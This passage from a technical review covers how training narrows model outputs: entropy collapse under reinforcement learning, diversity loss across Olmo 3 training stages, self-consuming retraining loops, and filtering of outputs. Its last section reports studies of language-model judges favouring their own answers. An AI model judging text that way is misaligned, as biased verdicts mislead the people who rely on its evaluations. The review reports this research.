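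A builder could use this to stop an unpromising run early, but the formula describes runs in which nothing keeps entropy from falling. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and note that other teams, using different models or data from outside the loop, saw different patterns. When they controlled entropy directly, they found no fixed relationship between its level and performance, so low entropy isn't what makes a model accurate. Yue and colleagues also found that entropy only partly explained their results, because when they made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer questions than the base model at large k.

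### Which habit wins

Both studies used models whose original training data could not be examined. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to know what was in the data. The data included several collections of worked mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions in two styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 gave them in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers to school mathematics problems.

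A 150-million-parameter model that had been trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, but its pass@64 declined towards the end of training. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data switched to ordinary language instead, although it had used that format least at the start.

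In most runs, the format that was most accurate at the start won, but changing the pretraining data could alter this. One model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and switched to TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model began with a similar mix of answers and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1's, and its overall accuracy fell. An inferior option can also win in some urn models, but here the starting shares were nearly the same in both runs, so a builder can't predict the winner from those shares alone.

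### Longer training and the evidence from 2026

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they examined were too short. The best-known case for this view is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. But longer training has its own problems. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, simply extending one run caused a sudden drop in performance on a set of competitive programming problems. In other cases, progress stopped while the model moved sharply away from its reference model. Making the current model the new reference and clearing the optimiser's stored state allowed training to continue. Because the penalty then measures distance only from the new reference, repeated resets can let the model drift much further from its starting point than the penalty suggests.

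The question is still open, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the version from each stage of training. On a test of school mathematics, the base model got 56% of questions right with one attempt per question, and versions trained by reinforcement learning alone got between 50% and 61%. With 16 attempts, these versions all solved 94–97%, about the same as every other model in the study.

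On easy problems, then, all the models can produce a solution, but some do so more reliably than others. That fits Yue and colleagues' interpretation, but scores this close to 100% can't show whether training lets a model solve hard problems it couldn't solve before. The published comparisons also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, often trained on a few thousand questions. This makes them a poor basis for predicting what much larger runs can achieve, though they are a good reason to measure pass@k before and after a run.

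### Where a model loses its variety

Reinforcement learning is often the last of several training stages, so a difference between a base model and a finished one may come from an earlier stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, programming, summarising and story writing. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using a program that turns text into numbers.

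The Think and Instruct models went through the same three stages. The first was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The second was *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse. The third was reinforcement learning. The Think models learned to write out long reasoning from about 2.3 million examples produced by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. A third line of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

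The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the first two lines came before reinforcement learning. In the Think models, reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks, mainly programming and summarising, but recovered only about a twentieth of what they had lost. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these models had so little variety left that they could rediscover other answers during training. Some large losses don't show up in the averages. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

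The study can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because the two lines used different examples at each stage and the Instruct models started from a model that had already narrowed. The Instruct models regained a median of 40% of the lost variety after fine-tuning on broader data, which suggests that the number of sources matters. A team that trains a model on answers from one or two teacher models should expect most of the narrowing to happen at that stage, whatever it does later.

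RL-Zero's 93% does not necessarily contradict the near-zero entropy that Cui and colleagues found in models trained straight from the base. The 93% comes from comparing the meaning of whole answers, while the entropy concerns the choice of the next token. The models and training runs were also different. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it improved less, reaching at most 61% accuracy on the same school mathematics where the Think models reached 93%.

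Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, compared with 57–64% in mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test. Almost all the variety lost on that programming test therefore came from removing wrong programs. Telling the Think models to answer without writing out their reasoning made them less accurate and didn't restore the variety.

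### Learning one good move when there are several

Board games let researchers measure how much variety a model loses unnecessarily, because a program can work out every good move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on noughts and crosses and three variants of it. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so their results concern supervised fine-tuning, the stage where the Think models lost most of their variety.

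Getting better at a game should reduce variety to some extent, since a good player avoids bad moves. Sha and colleagues calculated the most entropy that a player with a given accuracy could have. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the player chooses an optimal one with probability p, the maximum in bits is

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. The player reaches this maximum by choosing equally among the good moves and equally among the bad ones. With six legal moves, three of them optimal, a player who is right 90% of the time can have up to 2.05 bits of entropy. A player who always chooses between the same good move and the same bad one has only 0.47 bits at the same accuracy.

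Fine-tuning on a single optimal move for each position reduced the variety of the model's moves to well below the maximum. Much of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before the model had become very accurate. Writing out reasoning before each move also usually reduced variety, often without making the moves better. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model may start with a slight preference for a move and then strengthen that preference as it writes out its reasoning.

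Their remedy was to include every optimal move in the training data. They compared two datasets with the same positions and the same number of examples, one repeating a single optimal move for each position and the other including all of them. Training on all the moves preserved much more variety, but it tended to make the model less accurate when it answered directly. Combining it with written reasoning gave the best balance of variety and accuracy. The remedy depends on finding the alternatives. A solver can list them for noughts and crosses, but training a model to write proofs would require collecting several different proofs of each theorem.

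Making the fine-tuned model's output more random added little variety. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8, which flattens the probabilities, increased the entropy of the original model's games by 0.73 but that of the fine-tuned model's games by only 0.09. If reinforcement learning follows, it will start from a model that rarely tries the alternatives, so a group of eight answers will usually include none of them.

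### Entropy bonuses

The most direct way to keep a model trying alternatives is to add its entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to tune. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the model did no better than with other methods.

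An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty about every token, including those with only one sensible choice. Other methods focus on particular tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checked its own work. Its method adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, so training gives these tokens more weight without rewarding entropy itself.

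Cui and colleagues instead restrained the few tokens that reduce entropy most. In one version, Clip-Cov, they left 0.02% of tokens out of the update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. In another, KL-Cov, they penalised changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total. They compared both with ordinary GRPO and with *clip-higher*, which allows larger increases in a token's probability. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

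| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Much of KL-Cov's advantage with the larger model came from two competition tests, where it gained about 15 points each. It gained an average of about three points on the other five. Preserving entropy can therefore make a model more accurate, but these scores don't measure whether it can still solve as many questions at large k.

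*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell further were also worse *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. A builder who uses confidence to choose later training data may therefore be relying on a signal that earlier training made less reliable.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

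Many teams use a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference version, usually the model as it was at the start of reinforcement learning. In theory, this should protect rare correct methods, because the distribution that maximizes reward minus the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the reference version.

Experiments disagree about whether the penalty helps. When Zhao and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept some answers in a second format, pass@64 stayed stable and pass@1 was about the same. Yue and colleagues compared a coefficient of 0.001 with no penalty and also found similar pass@1, but pass@128 was much lower with the penalty. Cui and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised entropy but reduced performance. The Olmo 3 Think models regained variety without a penalty.

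The different coefficients may explain part of this, since Zhao and colleagues saw little difference between a coefficient of 0.001 and no penalty. The choice of reference model also matters, because the penalty preserves any narrowing already in that model. Neither point explains why the penalty lowered pass@128 for Yue and colleagues, so a builder should test it at several strengths and judge the results by both accuracy and pass@k at large k.

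### Extra reward for rare correct answers

A third approach gives a correct answer more reward if the model seldom produces it. In the example with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, the rare correct method would need a reward of about 3.8, compared with 1 for the common one, to keep from falling further behind it in the first update. A smaller bonus would slow this relative decline but not stop it.

The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. The covariance formula implies that rewarding rare correct answers raises entropy, and clip-higher has a similar effect. GRPO commonly stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one round of updates, so a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the higher limit increased entropy and improved performance early on, but training later became unstable and performance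 declined.

A bonus can't reward an answer that the model doesn't write. Larger groups help, but when Yue and colleagues increased the group from 8 answers to 32, pass@k improved only slightly and the base model still overtook the trained one. A bonus for rarity can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues' trained model answered six competition questions correctly, but less than 5% of the time, and for two of them none of its correct answers came from sound reasoning. A team that rewards rare answers more therefore needs to check the reasoning as well as the result.

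## Retraining on one's own outputs without selecting among them

A generative model can lose variety by training on its own outputs even if no reward, filter or person favors some of them over others. Researchers call repeated training on a model's own outputs a *self-consuming loop*. In the equations for two competing sources, this is the case a = 1, where only chance changes the shares. Each round's training data are a finite sample of what the model can produce, so some kinds of output appear slightly too often and others too rarely. The next model learns those proportions and adds chance errors of its own.

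The loss depends mainly on whether new outputs *replace* the earlier data or *accumulate* alongside them.

### Chance drift in a normal distribution

Suppose a model is a normal distribution with variance V. It generates n numbers, and the next model is the normal distribution that fits them best. The *maximum-likelihood* estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean:

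V′ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

If the old model has variance V, the average squared distance of its n samples from its mean is V in expectation. The new variance is measured from the sample mean x̄ instead, which lowers this average by the squared distance between x̄ and the old mean. That squared distance is V/n in expectation, so the expected new variance is (1 − 1/n)V. After T rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵀ times the original. After 100 rounds, about 37% is left with 100 samples per round, and about 99% with 10,000.

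These figures are averages over many runs of the loop, and a few runs with unusually high variance raise them. With n = 100, half of all runs keep less than about 13% of the variance after 100 rounds, and about two thirds end with between 3% and 56%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the average loss, but half of all runs still keep less than about 36%. This happens because the changes multiply. For example, a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the starting variance.

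Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, showed that when the mean is known, the average squared error of the variance estimate meanwhile grows without limit. This is because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs, which dominate the average, while almost all the others lose their variety. Anyone who says that a loop "collapses" should therefore specify whether they mean error or lost variety.

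With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance that the model loses becomes variance between the means of different runs. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the model's mean is typically 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started, in a random direction. The variance of the mean across runs is then 63% of the original variance, exactly the amount the average model has lost. If a thousand teams ran the loop separately and pooled their outputs, the pool would have about the same variance as the original data.

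Larger samples slow the drift. Xu and colleagues consider a simpler case in which the variance is fixed at 1 and the model learns only the mean. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error is 100/n if every sample has size n, 6.2/n if the sample size grows in proportion to the round number, and 2/n if it doubles every round. They prove that for a broad class of models, the sample size must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded forever, and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased. Doubling soon becomes impractical because it multiplies the sample size by about a million in 20 rounds.

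A short pilot may miss the drift. In the same example, a second model trained only on the first model's outputs has about a 35% chance of being closer to the true mean than the first.

### Why rare categories disappear first

The simplest model of categorical data sets each category's new probability to its share of the sample. A category with probability q is missing from a sample of n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Common categories may lose share in one round and regain it in the next, but a missing category gets a new probability of zero, so the model never generates it again.

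The following table shows how likely a category is to have disappeared when every round has 10,000 examples and replaces the last.

| Original share | Expected examples in the first round | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 1% | 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

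Shumailov and colleagues show that only one category eventually remains, and that each category's chance of being that one equals its original share of the data. A category with 1% of the data therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing. With 10,000 examples a round, however, one of two equally common categories would take about 14,000 rounds on average to disappear. Over a realistic number of rounds, the likely damage is the loss of rare categories, which may hardly affect a measure dominated by common ones.

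Neural networks rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so they lose examples less completely than in this table. But the remaining probability comes from how the network generalises, and it doesn't restore the particular facts in the missing examples.

### The experiment behind the term "model collapse"

A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made the term *model collapse* widely known. They use it to describe how successive generative models degenerate when each model's outputs enter the next one's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. They identify chance errors from finite samples, errors from models that cannot represent the true distribution, and errors from imperfect training procedures.

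They tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model wrote the next 64 tokens for every block. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated each experiment five times.

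Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any original data, they lost performance, in the paper's words, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The starting value of 34 suggests that perplexity rose by 20–28 points, which would still leave the later models much better than the model before fine-tuning. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

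Later models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote that something "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance, because the models wrote with *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step (here, five) and so produces more probable text than a fair sample would. Two other choices may have reduced the damage. The prompts always came from the real articles, so they stayed as varied as before, and the researchers based later generations on whichever model did best on real validation data.

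### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the original data need not disappear. They analysed linear models and showed that collapse isn't inevitable if training keeps the full original dataset, according to Wang, Niu and Li in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). Xu and colleagues also credit Kazdan and colleagues with work on accumulating data.

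The normal distribution shows why keeping all the earlier data limits drift. If every round adds n numbers and discards none, the newest numbers make up 1/k of the training data in round k. A chance error in them therefore moves the model's mean only 1/k as far as in a replace loop, and adds 1/k² as much to the variance of that mean. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6 (about 1.64), so the variance of the total drift stays bounded however long the loop runs. For the same reason, round k multiplies the model's expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance levels off at about 98% of its original value.

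| After 100 rounds with n = 100 | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance left | 37% | 98% |
| Variance left in the median run | 13% | 97% |
| Typical error of the mean, in original standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.13 |

By the hundredth round, only 1% of the accumulated data are real. But the real data shaped every later model, so much of the synthetic data repeats what they contain. Accumulation also prevents any category in the original dataset from disappearing.

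Part of the benefit comes from training on more data, since the accumulated set grows to 10,000 numbers by the end. A replace loop that started from the same 100 real numbers and then generated 10,000 every round would also have about 98% of the variance left, on average, after 100 rounds. But it would keep losing variance afterwards, while the accumulating loop would lose almost no more. Ott (2025) found in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the loop retains earlier data.

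### When accumulation is enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the guarantee to a much broader class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. They assume that all the candidate distributions have the same support, that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the data carry information about every parameter. Each round's sample must also be large enough, but the required size grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The final model's error is then, with high probability, at most a constant times √(log(4d/δ)/n), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the accepted chance of failure, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The theorem doesn't give numerical values for its constants, so a builder can't use it to calculate a safe sample size.

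Barzilai and Shamir constructed a family of distributions in which the first model is almost perfect but the second can be badly wrong, even though the original data remain in the training set. The true data all lie between 0 and 1, but the first model puts a tiny probability, of the order of 1/n, on numbers between 2 and 3. In about one run in five, at least one of its n outputs falls there. The family also includes extremely narrow spikes, and placing a spike on one such output raises the likelihood so much that the second model gives the spike far too much weight.

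In a second construction, collapse eventually occurs at any sample size n, and the number of rounds it takes can grow as slowly as log log n. Both constructions are artificial and depend on tiny parameter changes producing huge changes in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir think this kind of collapse is unlikely without such abrupt changes. A builder could look for these changes by retraining on slightly different samples of the same data and comparing the outputs.

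If no new real data arrive, accumulation can roughly preserve the first model's accuracy but can't keep improving it. Wang and colleagues consider a loop that also receives new real data every round. If a fraction α of each round's new data is real, and the learner's error on n clean examples falls at least as fast as n^(−p), then the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α. With p = 0.5 and 60% real data, the loop has the same guaranteed rate as clean training, and the bound on error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. With 10% real data, the number of rounds must increase by a factor of 1,024 to halve the bound. These are upper bounds, so actual error may fall faster.

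The real data also have to be representative. Wang and colleagues prove that if these data have a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If the bias shrinks over time, the loop can still approach the true distribution.

A learner's tendencies can also determine the outcome of repeated retraining. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive networks trained on generated data can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading, though it covers only a simple type of network.

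### Restarting from the base model

A loop can train on the previous round's outputs without keeping that round's parameters. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared a loop that fine-tuned the original OPT-125m base model on each new set of outputs with one that continued training the latest model. Both loops ran for 50 generations with about 1,000 short passages in each, and neither trained on any real text after the start. Both always used real passages from software documentation as prompts for generating new text.

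To measure variety, researchers converted the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into lists of 384 numbers and calculated a log-determinant, which falls when the answers spread over fewer directions. It fell by 151 when training restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when training continued from the latest model. The geometric mean of the spread across the 384 directions fell to about 67% of its original level in the first case and 2% in the second.

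In the run with restarts, most of the loss occurred by about the eighth generation, and the measure then fluctuated around a similar level. In the run without restarts, the loss reached 656 by generation 11, shrank to 266 by generation 16, and grew to 2,192 at generation 42. The tenfold difference between the runs at the end therefore depends partly on when the experiment stopped.

Restarting didn't preserve variety by every measure. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 73% to 33% with restarts and from 72% to 25% without them. A second, more conservative measure by Gu and colleagues fell by 142 with restarts and by only 2 without. They attribute this reversal to the measure's loose bound on the data it doesn't examine. Restarting probably stops damage from building up in the parameters, but each new model still learns any narrowing already in the text.

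### When outputs match the training data

Gu and colleagues' models generated text with *nucleus sampling* at a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that such settings remove rare outputs from the next training set.

If a model fits a normal distribution but generates only the central 95% of its values, the next model fitted to those values has about 76% of the variance, however large the sample. After ten such rounds, about 6% of the original variance is left. Sampling error alone would leave 90% after ten rounds, even with samples of just 100.

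Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how such biases grow when people post a model's outputs online and developers later collect them as training data. In their example, a dataset contains indistinguishable pictures of health workers, 67% labelled as nurses and the rest as doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label labels every new picture "nurse". Adding as many of these newly labelled pictures as the dataset already holds raises the share of nurses to 83%. A model that labels pictures "nurse" 67% of the time gets more individual labels wrong but leaves the proportion unchanged.

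They call a training method *uniformly faithful* if its models reproduce the proportions in whatever data they train on, to within some error δ. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total bias never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m.

The limit is five times δ when 80% of new labels come from the model, and twice δ when 50% do. A builder can therefore train one model, measure how far its outputs depart from the proportions in its data, and estimate the possible damage before starting the loop. The estimate may be too low, because the first model's error may be smaller than the largest error the method can make.

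In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the model predicted dogs at close to that rate. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved because the dataset had grown. Predictions shifted much more for photographs of activities that were already labelled as showing women more often than men. In these, 70% of the labels were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied 50%. For activities with more male labels, predictions became more male.

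Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences from the web. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. Human completions averaged 0.1 quotation marks. With nucleus sampling, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the loop, but with beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The beam search increase exceeded the estimated limit, which assumes faithful outputs that beam search doesn't produce.

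Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model by training it for five times as many steps reduced the final average to 0.8. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the data's proportions even when it gives only its most likely output. Overfitting also made the text less coherent and raised the memorisation rate from 11% to 25%. A sampling method that stays close to the full distribution is probably a better first choice if the project can tolerate some less likely outputs.

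### Laboratory loops and deployed models

None of these experiments measured a deployed model, so they can't show whether any system in use in 2026 has collapsed. Shumailov and colleagues and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned very small models on small datasets, and most or all of the data in later rounds were synthetic. Developers of large models can keep their older data, collect new human text and filter the outputs they train on. The web also isn't a closed loop. Taori and Hashimoto point out that people choose which outputs to post, that one system's outputs can feed another, and that the amount of model-written material changes over time.

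Wang and colleagues write that developers already train models on model-written material, both deliberately and by collecting it from the web, and that such material is hard to identify reliably. This shows that developers are exposed to the problem, but not how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues cite one experiment closer to that situation, in which a language model was repeatedly retrained on its own outputs along with new real data. The text stayed largely coherent but became less diverse.

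The Olmo 3 Think models, which came from a real development process, lost most of their variety when they were trained on answers from two teacher models. This was a single round of training on other models' outputs, so it suggests that synthetic data can narrow a model considerably, but it doesn't show that the loss grows from one generation to the next.

A developer could test for the effect by training two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, one with recent web pages and one with pages from before language models became common. Comparing the models' answers about rare subjects that both collections cover would be more informative than comparing their average scores. The test would still be imperfect because human writing on the web has changed over the same period. Comparing successive commercial models wouldn't settle the question, because they also differ in size, training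 methods and other data.

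## Selecting which of the model's outputs it learns from

A filter on a model's outputs can remove as much variety in one round as chance removes in almost two hundred. Suppose a model is a normal distribution, and a filter keeps the half of its outputs closest to the mean. These outputs lie within a = 0.674 standard deviations of the mean, and their variance, as a share of the original, is

1 − 2aφ(a)/0.5 ≈ 0.143,

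where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a. If each new model is a normal distribution that matches the outputs that passed, about 14% of the variance is left after one round, 2% after two and 0.3% after three. Generating more outputs doesn't help. In a loop without selection, with 100 outputs per round, the expected variance takes about 194 rounds to fall to 14%.

A filter that keeps the top half of the outputs, instead of the central half, leaves 36% of the variance and raises the mean by 0.80 standard deviations. In the next round, the standard deviation is only 60% as large, so the mean rises only 60% as far. However many rounds follow, the total rise is at most 2.0 of the original standard deviations. Selection improves the model only while its outputs still vary, and each round reduces that variation.

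### When people keep the outputs they like

Image generators often show several pictures for one prompt and let the user pick a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains pictures that Midjourney users picked this way, so later models can train on their choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a person sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is its reward. The next model trains on the picks.

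Suppose a model makes two kinds of picture equally often, and one kind has a reward 1 higher than the other. A person shown one of each picks the higher-reward kind 73% of the time. After one round, the higher-reward kind makes up 62% of the training data if people choose between two pictures drawn at random from the model's outputs, and 68% if they choose among four. With two pictures at a time, it makes up 93% after five rounds and 99.7% after ten. As the number of pictures people choose among, K, grows, the loop approaches the replicator equation without an anchor.

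Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward available. The average therefore keeps rising until all the outputs have the same reward. If the original model gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. A small difference in reward leads to the same result as a large one, only more slowly.

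The result can still be varied, because outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, as they do under the replicator equation. If people liked all pictures of birds equally and liked everything else less, the model would end up making only pictures of birds, but with the same variety of birds as before. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that can match any distribution.

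In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model generated 50,000 images each round, and simulated choices kept 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's probability for the most likely class. Although this reward didn't specify a class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

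The classes stayed roughly equal when two thirds of each round's training data came from real photographs. Real data offers less protection when people choose maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that real data pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but that a limited amount couldn't counteract choices designed to mislead the model. People's tastes may also change in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity among the risks of this feedback.

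### Selecting towards one target while keeping all the data

Keeping all the earlier data preserves about 98% of the variance in a loop with 100 samples per round and no selection, but it only slows the loss when there is selection. Suppose every round adds a batch the same size as the original data, and the filter again keeps the central half of what the model generates. Each new batch has 14.3% of the current variance, so the round that brings the training set to k batches, counting the original data, multiplies its variance by 1 − 0.857/k.

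| Rounds | Variance left if new data replace old | Variance left if all data stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 57% |
| 10 | under 0.000001% | 14% |
| 100 | practically none | 2% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.3% |

Keeping the original data at a fixed share of the training data works better. With a share of 10%, the variance settles at about 11% of its original value, and with a share of half, it settles at 54%.

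Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Their model is a normal distribution in any number of dimensions, refitted each round to all the data so far. A filter keeps the fixed fraction of new outputs nearest a target. The model's mean converges to the target and its variance to zero, at least as fast as t^(−ψ) after t rounds, where the positive number ψ depends on the filter. This rate is a *power law*. In the example above, ψ is 0.857, so ten times as many rounds leave about a seventh of the variance.

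The theorem assumes that the filter's score has a single peak in the region around the target, and that the model starts in that region and stays there. It doesn't cover a checker that accepts every correct answer regardless of its form. Keeping a fixed fraction of outputs also matters, because the filter becomes stricter as the outputs become more alike. If the filter instead keeps everything within one original standard deviation of the mean, most outputs soon pass, and about 11% of the variance is left after ten rounds even if new data replace old. A fixed standard therefore preserves more variety than a ranking.

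Qiao and colleagues considered organisations that can't pool their records, such as hospitals. A hospital that keeps the synthetic records most like those of its own patients may discard accurate records of patients it rarely sees. To simulate this, they divided real images unevenly among ten parties and used each party's images to guide the selection. In each round, they kept a quarter of the generated images, added them to a pool, and drew the next training set from that pool. They trained the first generator on the original training images but didn't add those images to the pool.

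The table shows results after ten rounds. The first number in each cell is the *Fréchet inception distance*, which measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The second is *recall*, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the model reproduces.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 / 0.48 | 95 / 0.53 | 96 / 0.28 |
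| Nearest to cluster centres | 102 / 0.40 | 89 / 0.53 | 87 / 0.48 |
| Nearest to the average real image | 116 / 0.35 | 111 / 0.58 | 87 / 0.46 |
| Matching the covariance of real images | 115 / 0.47 | 131 / 0.55 | 92 / 0.51 |
| Shared average reference | 85 / 0.57 | 69 / 0.63 | 75 / 0.62 |
| Separate scores from all parties | 71 / 0.58 | 65 / 0.71 | 69 / 0.71 |

Selection with local references did worse than random selection on distance in four of the nine comparisons, and it reduced recall only on CIFAR-10. The experiments show that a biased reference can make selection harmful, but not that it always does. Faces may be easier because even an unrepresentative set of faces shows what faces have in common.

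The last two rows use the remedy that Qiao and colleagues proposed, which relies on the *Wasserstein distance*, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The parties exchange intermediate points between distributions instead of raw data. They can use these points to build a *barycentre*, a shared average that minimises the total distance to all their datasets. Alternatively, every party can score every candidate, and the system then chooses a set that serves all of them, giving less credit for each additional image that suits the same party. This second method did better, but the parties have to repeat the calculation whenever the candidates change. Both methods can reproduce a bias that most parties share, and neither formally guarantees privacy without further protection.

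### Do language-model judges prefer familiar text?

A language model acting as the judge uses what it learned in training as its reference. If it favours text like its own, the loop has a familiarity preference. Two studies from 2024 raised this possibility. Panickssery and colleagues found that models' preference for their own news summaries correlated with their ability to recognise them. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to perplexity, which suggests that judges may favour text they find predictable.

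A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't tell which answer is right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed the first possibility by comparing each judge's scores with scores from three other models. It found that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training data affected the bias.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges vote for their own bad answers out of self-preference or poor judgement. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. If the judge was just as likely to vote for that answer, its original vote reflected poor judgement rather than self-preference.

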